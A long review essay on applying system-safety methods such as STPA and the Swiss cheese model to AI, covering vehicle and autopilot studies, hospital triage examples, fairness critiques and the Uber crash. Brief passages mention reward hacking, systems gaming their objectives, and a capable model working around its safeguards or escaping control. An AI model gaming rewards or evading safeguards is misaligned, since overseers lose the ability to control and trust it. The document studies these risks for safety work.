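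The analysis groups the car's parts by function into sensing, planning and acting, so a pedestrian detector trained on photographs would look the same in the diagram as one written by hand. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues kept likelihood in their assessment, though Leveson might have preferred to drop it. They passed their hazards to the standard's risk assessment, which rates each one by its severity, how often drivers would be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it.

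*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studies a neural network autopilot for a proposed flight test. After learning by trial and error in simulation, the network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted lead aircraft. The aircraft it steered would stand in for an unmanned one but carry a safety pilot. The team, led by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used STPA to write safety requirements for the whole test, including the ground station and the lead aircraft, before anyone built the system. They describe their study as the first to apply STPA to a neural network controller with a safety filter around it.

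The filter sits between the network and the aircraft's controls. If x is the state of the aircraft and u_des is the command the network wants to give, the filter sends this command instead:

u_act = argmin over u of ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Each BC_i is a rule, for example about distance from the lead aircraft. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the network's own, so a safe command passes through unchanged. An aircraft at exactly the minimum distance has not broken any limit yet, but if it is closing too fast to stop, a collision may already be unavoidable. The rules therefore restrict how quickly the aircraft can approach a limit.

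The filter does not depend on how the network chose its command, so the engineers could treat the network as a black box. The filter works because instruments can measure the distance between two aircraft at every moment. The hypothetical hospital could build a filter that stops the model from ranking patients whose records have not arrived, but not one that stops it from ranking urgent patients too low, because nobody can measure a patient's true urgency while they wait.

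### Extending the analysis into training

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that combined STPA with learning systems, 18 of them from 2021 or later. Automated road vehicles were the most common subject. Others included ships, drones, a smart television and robots that work alongside people. Only two papers covered the system's development as well as its operation, and none examined anything smaller than a whole component.

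Qi and colleagues thought this was a serious gap. Engineers can normally trace a failure in conventional software from what they know about how it works, but a failure in a learned model may come from the data, the network design or the training. They proposed DeepSTPA, which keeps the usual steps of STPA but expands the control structure. It adds the developers and each stage of their work, from preparing data to deployment, and divides the model into its layers.

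They demonstrated DeepSTPA on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error, which they took from an earlier paper:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list damage to the car, damage to its surroundings, and injury to people.
2. **Control structure.** Developers write a reward function and simulated scenarios, train the network, test it and install it in the car. Inside the network, the first layers extract features from the input and the last layer selects an action.
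3. **Unsafe control actions.** A developer might write a reward function that omits a secondary goal, or choose a bad training setting. One layer might extract too little information from its input. The network might also misjudge how good each action is.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The network might misjudge actions because it generalizes poorly to new situations, or because it rarely received a reward during training.
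5. **Safety requirements.** Developers should vary the training data, balance trying new actions against repeating good ones, replay past experiences to the network, and add extra rewards to guide it.

The unsafe control action about misjudgment shows a problem with dividing a model this way. The network estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward from taking action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the true values are 9 for braking and 2 for coasting. If the network estimates 5 for braking and 6 for coasting, the car coasts into the obstacle. If it estimates 5 and 1, both estimates are wrong but the car still brakes. A gap between estimated and true values can therefore cause an unsafe action, but is not unsafe in itself. In ordinary STPA, it would belong in the next step.

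The requirements are also weaker than they look, because they recommend standard training techniques but don't specify how reliably the car must brake or in what conditions. One of these techniques, replaying stored experiences, is already part of the training stage Qi and colleagues describe. Extra rewards can even make things worse by encouraging reward hacking.

Qi and colleagues concluded that DeepSTPA was more effective than STPA, though slower and harder to use. Their evidence was a table in which they rated STPA as finding hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". They did not count the hazards each method found, and they took the STPA results from another group's analysis, which covered a basic braking system and no learned model.

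They also claimed that the original STPA cannot find developers' mistakes because its control structure leaves development out. Most analysts had left it out, but the method doesn't require that. The STPA of the hospital included the vendor as a controller and found the danger in monthly retraining without any extension to the method. The development half of DeepSTPA is therefore mainly a reminder to include development, though many analysts clearly needed it. It would help the hospital too. During data preparation, someone at the vendor decided what the software should put in a blank field. An analyst who asked when "fill in a normal value" would be unsafe could find the problem with ambulance patients without examining the model's layers.

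*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one vehicle project that used STPA to write requirements for learned perception components and another that analyzed deep neural networks as part of the entire driving system. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), however, most studies still focused on separate modules of conventional systems and had not comprehensively analyzed "end-to-end" driving, in which learning covers the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions.

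### What practitioners thought of it

Most of these analysts came from engineering, whereas people who assess the social effects of machine learning at technology companies had much less contact with hazard analysis. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed practitioners about hazard analysis for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* and found many difficulties in fitting it into AI development. Their study had eight participants, according to Rismani and colleagues, who ran a larger study for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*.

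Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. Participants assessed risks by reading about similar technologies, brainstorming possible harms, testing models and reviewing how product teams worked. They did not share a definition of a social or ethical risk. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm, while engineers often think about failure.

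The interviewer then introduced FMEA using the example of a car tire, and STPA using a new surgical technique. Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a sounder structure. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and what those stakeholders could lose, and that it shows several places to intervene. Some noticed that FMEA, by contrast, gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model.

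They also expected both methods to be hard to adopt. Companies reward product teams for launches, and an ethics analyst described risk assessment as work that "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Ethics review was optional in some places, and it was often unclear who was responsible for a dataset or component that several teams used. STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA because it was less familiar and needed more coordination between teams. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

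Other objections concerned the methods themselves. A researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA requires once the losses and hazards are identified. An ethicist warned that control loops would be a poor substitute for real social relationships. Several participants wondered how either method could work for a language model with no defined use. Rismani and colleagues added that neither method can determine whether a technology should exist. For example, an analyst could slightly improve the safety of software that guesses people's gender without addressing the objection to automating that judgment.

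Participants had no expertise in safety engineering and gave only first impressions. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten minutes discussing it. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, so the interviews provide little evidence of whether the people who would have to change the designs would cooperate. The reported obstacles are more convincing than the reported benefits, because participants knew their own companies well and had only just heard of STPA.

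### Both methods on a text-to-image model

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, then did the analyses themselves. The analyses covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for "adult" content, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product to plan a video for a client.

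| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| The filmmaker's use | 11 | 9 |

The two methods produced 47 entries in total, with a good deal of overlap. For example, both showed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalized groups, so the model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups described. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed before.

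STPA also found problems between teams. The staff who set ethical requirements for the data might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. The product team might also never see what the output filter blocked, and so set the model's limits badly. FMEA missed the late requirements because the analysts had listed the steps for filtering data, which did not include communication between teams. Rismani and colleagues named no problem that only FMEA found, though they considered FMEA especially thorough for examining a process step by step.

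The STPA's six losses are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, which the analysts drew from what artists and developers said they valued. The list omits harm to people depicted in fake sexual images. The analysts mentioned that harm when they discussed the FMEA results, but in the STPA, harmful content in the training data leads only to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. The omission comes from the choice of stakeholders rather than from STPA itself, but an analysis that starts from losses will give little weight to people who were not consulted.

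Neither analysis covered the inside of the model. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to divide a generative model into components or draw it as a control structure, as some of the practitioners in the earlier interviews had expected. Qi and colleagues had done this for a much smaller network, but with doubtful results. Rismani and colleagues argued that STPA can still be useful when a model's internals are opaque, because they found all these problems without detailed information about any model. They also avoided the problem of undefined uses by choosing one user with one job. A developer would have to decide how many other users to analyze.

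The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so STPA took no longer than FMEA in this study. But the analyses were partial, and they described a plausible product rather than one company's actual system. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published research, a comparison that could show whether a problem was new but not whether it was likely or serious. They acknowledged that predictions of failures that have not happened are hard to validate.

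*From Silos to Systems* (2024) later gave step-by-step instructions for using STPA on AI systems. It advises analysts to carefully consider the peculiarities of machine learning when deciding in which contexts a control action would be unsafe.

### Proposals for frontier AI

Safety engineers have since proposed STPA and its accident model, STAMP, for the most advanced AI systems. In *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, presented at an MIT workshop, Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024) suggested that regulators use STAMP to work out which organization is responsible for an AI system's decisions. They asked whether the "system" to be regulated is the state, the company, the user or the language model. They presented a research plan and did not analyze a particular system.

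*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reviewed how the leading developers identify hazards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks by then. Some mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius argued that without one, a company cannot be highly confident that it has found every significant risk. Readers cannot tell how the developers arrived at the dangerous capabilities listed in these frameworks or what they left out, though the lists may be sensible.

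Mylius proposed that companies use STPA to supplement their existing safeguards and check them for gaps. A deployed model has input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident response procedures, which can interact badly even if each works on its own. Analysts can study those interactions without understanding the model's internal workings, which Mylius regarded as a separate research problem. He also suggested that language models could do part of the analysis, leaving less work for human experts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) discusses STPA in relation to the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

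Practitioners in the 2022 interviews wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they would consider it. The strongest evidence Mylius could offer was a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. The study concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the start. This is stronger evidence than a long list of possible hazards, but it is an estimate of what might have happened, and it concerns service reliability rather than harm from a learned model. The studies of cars, autopilots and image generators did not measure whether STPA reduced harm either.

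## The system-safety critique from fairness and accountability researchers

The engineers and auditors who tried STPA wanted to find hazards in particular products. Other researchers, who study the fairness and accountability of AI systems already in use, drew on the same tradition to argue that AI safety research was looking in the wrong place. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI harms arise from the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the software together with the people, organizations and rules around it.
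2. AI safety researchers analyze the model and its objective.
3. Their taxonomies of safety problems therefore misdescribe real accidents and miss many of the remedies.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe used real cases to argue that the taxonomies fall short. In later work, Dobbe drew on Leveson for a general reason to think that harm arises from the whole system. Both works cover what AI safety researchers study in less detail, and their main example is a single paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. In 2025, Dobbe found better evidence of this in an international report's definitions.

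### Three problems and four real cases

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems in the 2016 paper with real events and did not discuss the other two, reward hacking and distributional shift. They wrote the short paper for a workshop in 2020, when both were at the AI Now Institute in New York, and posted it online in 2024.

Raji and Dobbe matched safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm while a system learns, with two fatal crashes. One involved an Uber test car and the other a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver assistance system. Both companies were collecting data on public roads to improve their software. Raji and Dobbe argued that these products were effectively in public testing, so people should have expected the software to fail and should have asked whether the safety measures were adequate. This stretches the original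 term, because Amodei and colleagues were writing about agents that try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, which neither car was doing.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants anonymized subscriber records, researchers showed how to identify the subscribers, and subscribers sued. The case shows how much Amodei and colleagues' definition of side effects leaves out, because the harm came from the company's decision to release the data and not from anything the recommender did. It doesn't show that the definition is wrong, since Amodei and colleagues had set privacy aside as a separate problem. Raji and Dobbe add other harms that occur before anyone uses a model, such as collecting millions of faces to train facial recognition and paying people very little to label disturbing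 material.

Their example of scalable oversight, the problem of results that take too much time or money to check often, was a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. In 2018, regulators approved a new drug for tumors with a certain mutation based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

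Raji and Dobbe write that the program shut down as a result, but the article they cite for the shutdown dates from 2017, before the drug's approval. By their own account, no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, so the case is a product failure rather than an accident. It also fits the 2016 taxonomy fairly well, since the developers had to replace the evidence they wanted with a substitute that was easier to obtain.

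### What the crash investigators concluded

The Uber crash is the most important case for the critique. On March 18, 2018, the test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

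| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator, who is streaming a television show on her phone, looks down. |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. Later it classifies her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and that it cannot brake hard enough to avoid one. Its design rules out emergency braking just to soften a crash. |
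| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away. |

Uber had made several decisions that left the operator as the last protection. It deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also removed a second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked recordings to see whether operators were paying attention.

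Raji and Dobbe wrongly say the NTSB called Uber's inadequate safety culture the "official cause." The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Dobbe reported the findings correctly in 2022.

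The mistake weakens Raji and Dobbe's argument only a little. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the board voted 3–0 that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, but its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that had not put safety first. The board made six recommendations to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators, and Uber, but did not ask any of them for a better pedestrian detector. The investigators therefore agreed with Raji and Dobbe more about remedies than about the cause.

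In the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, a truck turned across the car's path and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* concludes that the crash probably happened because the truck driver failed to yield and the car's driver was inattentive, having relied too much on the automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods. Raji and Dobbe discuss the overreliance but leave out the truck driver.

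Investigators can describe the wider system correctly without having the power to change it. The NTSB sent recommendations to Tesla and other manufacturers, but in 2019 another Tesla drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the board reached nearly the same conclusion.

Raji and Dobbe drew three lessons from their cases. Researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, including integration and maintenance, as well as flaws in theory. They should test their safety problems against real cases. They should also consider everyone a system affects, and give those people a meaningful way to object, instead of asking only whether the system did what its designers intended.

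An engineer would recognize much of this from Leveson's work, but the paper does not cite her. Its safety references come mainly from machine learning, computer security and research on how people use automation. Dobbe connected these ideas to Leveson's work two years later.

### Leveson's seven lessons

Dobbe based his 2022 chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, on seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World*, and proposed what each would mean for AI:

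| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. | Look for hazards in the whole system. |
| Chains of events cannot adequately explain complex accidents. | Set constraints on people and organizations as well as software. |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. | Write down what a controller must achieve, be able to do, observe and know. |
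| Operators' errors are a product of their environment. | Keep designers, operators and affected people up to date on how the system behaves. |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe. | Include software suppliers in the hazard analysis. |
| Systems tend to move toward higher risk. | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect the change. |
| Blame is the enemy of safety. | Build an organization in which people can report problems and learn from them. |

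Dobbe illustrates the lesson about reliability with software that predicts crime. Even if developers remove measurable bias from the model's outputs, officers can still use the predictions to make more arrests in neighborhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next model. Correcting the outputs does not break this loop, much as testing the hospital's triage model for accuracy would not reveal how its rankings affect the next month's records.

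Dobbe repeats three of Leveson's design principles: give operators more than one way to keep the system safe, let them act in small steps with time for feedback, and make mistakes visible while people can still reverse them. These principles apply to the Uber crash, where the operator had to notice the danger herself and take over at once. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

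**The curse of flexibility** is Leveson's name for a problem specific to software. A bridge designer has to stop adding weight at some point, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. According to Leveson, nearly all serious accidents involving software over twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Outsourcing makes such flaws more likely because the programmers are further from people who know the setting. Dobbe thinks large language models are an especially clear example of the problem, since they are complex, serve many purposes and rarely have definite safety requirements.

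Dobbe takes the idea of **drift toward higher risk** from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who found that defenses tend to erode when organizations are under pressure to cut costs. The drift is predictable, so managers can look for it. Managers at the hypothetical hospital might track how often nurses override the triage model. A steady fall could mean that the model is improving or that the nurses have stopped checking it, and an audit could show which. Dobbe adds that audits should not be punitive and that staff will avoid a reporting system if nobody follows up on their reports or they fear the information will be used against them.

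**Just culture** is Sidney Dekker's approach to balancing safety with accountability. An organization agrees in advance how it will judge risky acts, keeps that process separate from performance reviews, and allows appeals. Staff should also have a say in who the judges are, so that managers do not choose them alone. A nurse who reports that she has been accepting every ranking would then know what to expect. The hospital could still hold her responsible for reckless behavior, but her report would also prompt it to look at her screen and workload.

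Dobbe's most serious example is the Dutch government's use of risk profiling to detect fraud. The government used SyRI to build risk profiles for benefits and tax fraud until a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the system and its legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority reported on the use of a risk classification system in the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes, and there were suicides.

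Dobbe analyzes the scandal using his four conditions for a controller. The system influenced decisions about families using inputs it should not have had, did not represent how a false accusation would affect them, and had no safeguard against one. He thinks officials would naturally have identified these hazards if they had included families' finances and health in their model of the process.

This seems too optimistic. Officials who cared only about fraud could have listed undetected fraud as the loss and used the same method to make the checks stricter. A hazard analysis protects people from false accusations only if somebody counts those accusations as a loss. Dobbe explains system safety well in this chapter but applies it briefly and in hindsight, without a full hazard analysis of any case.

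### Who may decide what counts as safe

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) considered whose losses count. They argued that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means, because people may not have agreed on a standard for it to express.

The first version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had "normative uncertainty" in its subtitle. The 2021 paper uses that term for norms that a system does not know but could learn. If the hospital's doctors agree on how quickly they should see a patient with chest pain, a model might learn the rule from their decisions. Normative *indeterminacy* means that no standard exists yet. If the hospital has never decided whether catching more heart attacks justifies missing an extra stroke, a model cannot learn the answer from past decisions.

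Dobbe and colleagues think that research on value alignment, which aims to build systems that learn what people value, wrongly assumes that the answers already exist. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who says that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter to a similar degree but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang was writing about one person's choices, but choosing between such options becomes political when patients, nurses and managers have different interests and unequal power.

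The paper therefore asks developers to make explicit commitments about whom a system serves and how people can hold it to account. It treats dissent as feedback, because an unexpected objection may show that the specification is wrong. For example, a patient who asks why people who arrive by ambulance always seem to wait longer might reveal the problem with blank records before an engineer does.

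Dobbe and colleagues also say that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not just a procedure for achieving it. This goes too far, because a hospital could consult everyone about its triage model and still leave a man with internal bleeding in the queue. The hospital can use deliberation to decide which losses it must prevent, but it still has to prevent them.

### The critique in 2025 and 2026

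*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) turned from research papers to policy, responding to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris. The report's glossary defines a "system" as AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, leaving out users and organizations. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. These definitions are better evidence of a narrow, technical view of safety than a single research agenda from 2016 is.

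They do not show that everyone in the field holds this view. Dobbe acknowledges that the report recommends system safety, which it describes as covering organizational structures and human factors, but he objects that the executive summary omits this recommendation. The definition of safety also mentions nefarious uses and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, which depend on more than the model.

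Dobbe argues that the report confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition system that becomes more accurate can do more harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. He also objects to the phrase "unintended harm" for malfunctions that developers could foresee, because the phrase can shift responsibility to users who could not.

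He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler models may be the better choice in many safety-critical settings. The advice about simpler models is reasonable, but calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron conflicts with his premise that claims about software safety mean nothing without a context of use. That premise also rules out calling a general-purpose model unsafe without specifying a context. An analyst could still say that a model with many possible uses has more hazards to examine, and that nobody has examined most of them.

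Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a broader case from the history of disasters. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a classifier separates one group of cases from another. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book, which argued that carmakers blamed drivers for harms that better design could have reduced. Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that AI developers have yet to learn:

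- **Poor risk perception:** developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety.
- **Incentives:** companies reward launches, and safety reviewers cannot veto them.
- **Permanent rush:** companies release unfinished products that others then depend on.
- **No bad news:** managers sideline research that finds harm.
- **Safe parts in unsafe systems:** developers rely on filters and other add-ons without examining how the whole system behaves.
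- **Passing on responsibility:** companies put a "human in the loop" and blame that person when something goes wrong.

The last item describes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide. The hospital's nurse would be in a similar position if managers said after a death that she could have overridden the ranking.

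Kroll and colleagues also examine Raji and Dobbe's proposed remedy of giving affected people a say. They report a study of the US AI industry that found companies usually consult outsiders late, mainly seek commercially useful comments, and rarely include people who are affected by a product but do not use it. They warn that an official critic may achieve nothing without independence, information and influence over decisions.

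### How much the cases can show

Raji and Dobbe do not say how they chose their four cases or how many other incidents they considered. In one of the cases, Watson, doctors never used the system on actual patients. Four cases can show that a taxonomy leaves something out, but not how often the omission matters. The cases also cannot show that the taxonomy is useless, especially since Amodei and colleagues wrote it to organize experiments, not to guide accident investigators.

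Raji and Dobbe call their paper an initial investigation. They concede that the existing vocabulary covers a range of real problems, but ask for an expanded one. The cases support expanding it. For example, the 2016 taxonomy has no category for switching off a car's emergency braking, even though doing so removed a protection that might have helped Herzberg.

Kroll and colleagues have more cases, but they picked most of them because something went badly wrong. Many organizations rush their work and never have a disaster, so researchers would need to compare organizations that had accidents with similar ones that did not to find out how much rushing raises the risk. The lessons are still a sensible guide to what an auditor should ask, but they do not measure risk.

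### Hazards that begin in the model

Some dangers originate in the model. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it determined that the car was about to hit her. If the software had predicted her path correctly at the start, the car might have slowed in time, whatever the operator was doing.

One of the examples in "Unsafe at any AUC" supports the same objection. A US healthcare model was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but used past healthcare costs as a measure of need. Black patients spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues classify this as poor risk perception. Amodei and colleagues would have called it a wrong objective, which leads more directly to a remedy, predicting something closer to illness than to cost. The difference in spending had social causes,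 but the developers could change what the model predicted without first removing those causes.

System safety researchers can answer this objection with Leveson's distinction between causes and hazards. A misclassified pedestrian is a cause, and the hazard is a car too close to a person. The NTSB reasoned similarly when it said that the danger from an unfinished driving system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it. Engineers can work on the detector and the safeguards at the same time, and Kroll and colleagues say explicitly that they do not dismiss technical improvements.

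The answer is less convincing if a model might work around its safeguards. Yampolskiy and Fox raised this worry about machines smarter than people. An emergency brake works the same way no matter how badly the software classifies pedestrians, but whether a safeguard works against a capable agent may depend on the agent's objective. That objective would then matter to every other part of the analysis.

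Kroll and colleagues largely avoid this problem by rejecting questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and about hypothetical future inventions. They are right that such questions can distract from people whom AI is harming now. But in their first lesson they warn against too little imagination about what could go wrong, and in system safety, analysts are supposed to consider hazards before anyone has suffered a loss. Whether a future system could escape control is a reasonable question for a hazard analysis, even if the answer is no.

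### Where the system ends

Analysts who study the whole system need a way to decide where to stop. The NTSB's report on Tempe covers the software, the operator's phone, Uber's management, Arizona's rules and federal policy. It also describes a decorative brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath and that the city later replaced with rocks. An analyst could go on to investigate the phone itself, the investors who wanted quick results, or why Herzberg was crossing there.

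Dobbe follows Leveson in drawing the system boundary around conditions that the designers can at least partly control. Analysts assign responsibility for other conditions to someone else, such as a regulator. The NTSB follows a similar rule in practice, since it recommends only actions that the receiving organization has the power to take.

This keeps the analysis finite but leaves room for convenient choices. The hospital's vendor could say that it doesn't control staffing, and the hospital could say that it doesn't control training data, so nobody would examine how the two interact. Kroll and colleagues admit that a system's boundary is often hard to define firmly and that an analysis is valid only within its chosen frame. They add that a more detailed analysis may make people more likely to assume that a system that passes it is safe. They also leave open whether STAMP will work as well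 for AI, where developers specify behavior through examples instead of written procedures, and whether its language can adequately describe social harms.

Whoever draws the boundary also decides whose views the analysis includes. Dobbe ends his chapter by warning that system safety methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships." He does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants analysts to make it explicit and to involve vulnerable people in designing the controls.

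The STPA of the hypothetical hospital shows why the warning is needed. Its five controllers do not include patients, who appear only as people whom others observe, rank and treat, and as the source of complaints. An analyst who consulted patients might add them as a sixth controller, able to demand a second assessment when their pain gets worse. The hospital would then have to decide who must respond, and how quickly.

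## The Swiss cheese model and defence in depth

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model fits in a single drawing. Each safeguard between a hazard and a loss is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AI safety authors adopted the drawing in the early 2020s and tended to treat it as another name for defence in depth, the design principle of placing several safeguards against a hazard, although Reason's model also explained where the holes come from.

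### Active failures and latent conditions

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors, contrasts two ways of explaining a medical mishap. The "person approach" is to blame a nurse or surgeon for being careless or forgetful, and to respond with posters, retraining or discipline. The "system approach" is to assume that people make mistakes and to investigate how and why the safeguards failed. Reason observes that blaming individuals suits managers because it separates the mistake from anything the institution did.

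In Reason's account, the holes have two sources. An **active failure** is an unsafe act, such as a slip, a mistake or a broken rule, by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Active failures usually weaken a safeguard only briefly. A **latent condition** is a weakness that results from the decisions of designers, builders, senior managers or people who write procedures, and it may go unnoticed for years. Reason originally called these weaknesses latent "errors". According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), he changed the term because a sensible decision can also create one.

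Some latent conditions make mistakes more likely, as understaffing and fatigue do. Others leave lasting holes in the safeguards, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. In the hypothetical hospital, the triage screen that hides blank fields is a lasting hole, and cutting a nurse from the night shift makes mistakes more likely. If a tired nurse then misreads a name and sends the wrong patient to the doctor, that is an active failure.

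The man with internal bleeding waited too long even though the nurse had followed her instructions, so it is hard to find an active failure in his case. Reason thought that nearly all accidents, in medicine and elsewhere, combine active failures with latent conditions. However, Larouzee and Le Coze report that Reason had learned from accident reports, including those on the space shuttle Challenger, that a catastrophe can happen without any unsafe act by frontline staff.

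The holes also open, close and move. The nurse might notice how pale the man is on a quiet afternoon, when she has time to walk around the waiting room, but she probably wouldn't at three in the morning with forty people waiting. An inspector who visited in the afternoon would record a safeguard that can't be relied on at night.

Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat. He recommended building stronger defenses and draining the swamps where mosquitoes breed, which represent latent conditions. Managers can find and fix latent conditions before they contribute to an accident, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to predict.

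### The layers came first

Defence in depth predates the Swiss cheese model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator, which includes under the term access controls, physical barriers, "redundant and diverse key safety functions", and emergency response measures. The principle guides what engineers build but doesn't explain why accidents happen, and engineers can apply it without taking a view on the role of managers.

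Reason's Swiss cheese model grew out of the principle of defence in depth. In 1987 he was struggling with a book on human error while John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, was staying with him. One evening in a pub, Wreathall drew a series of overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes.

In the version Reason published in 1990, only the last of the five planes stood for safeguards. The other four stood for senior decision makers, line managers, preconditions such as trained staff and working equipment, and the productive work itself. A bad decision at the top could therefore weaken everything after it. Rob Lee, an Australian air accident investigator, came up with the cheese image in the early 1990s.

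The famous drawing comes from Reason's 2000 article, for which he simplified his model because doctors knew less about the subject than people in aviation or nuclear power. In this version, all the slices became safeguards. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the article distinguishes active failures from latent conditions but the drawing does not. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, similarly describes it as an earlier model with the causal pathways removed. When copied without the article, the drawing shows defence in depth with holes in the safeguards but does not explain why the holes exist.

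### What the slices became in AI safety

Hendrycks and colleagues included a "Swiss cheese model of ML Safety research" in their 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The slices stand for areas of research, and according to the accompanying text, work on all four of the agenda's problems (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) helps create layers of protection.

However, a research area provides a safeguard only when its results are put into use. A paper on detecting unusual inputs protects patients only after somebody builds a detector and a hospital installs it. The four areas also do different jobs, which a footnote in the agenda illustrates with a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor represents systemic safety, a warning sign represents monitoring, and being young enough to survive a fall represents robustness. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous,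 so it is closer to removing the hazard than to adding a barrier.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the four problems "interconnected and interdependent", which makes it difficult to draw them as separate slices. For instance, they suggest using anomaly detectors, a monitoring tool, to catch systems that are gaming their objectives, an alignment problem. If the detector has a blind spot, the monitoring and alignment slices have a hole in the same place.

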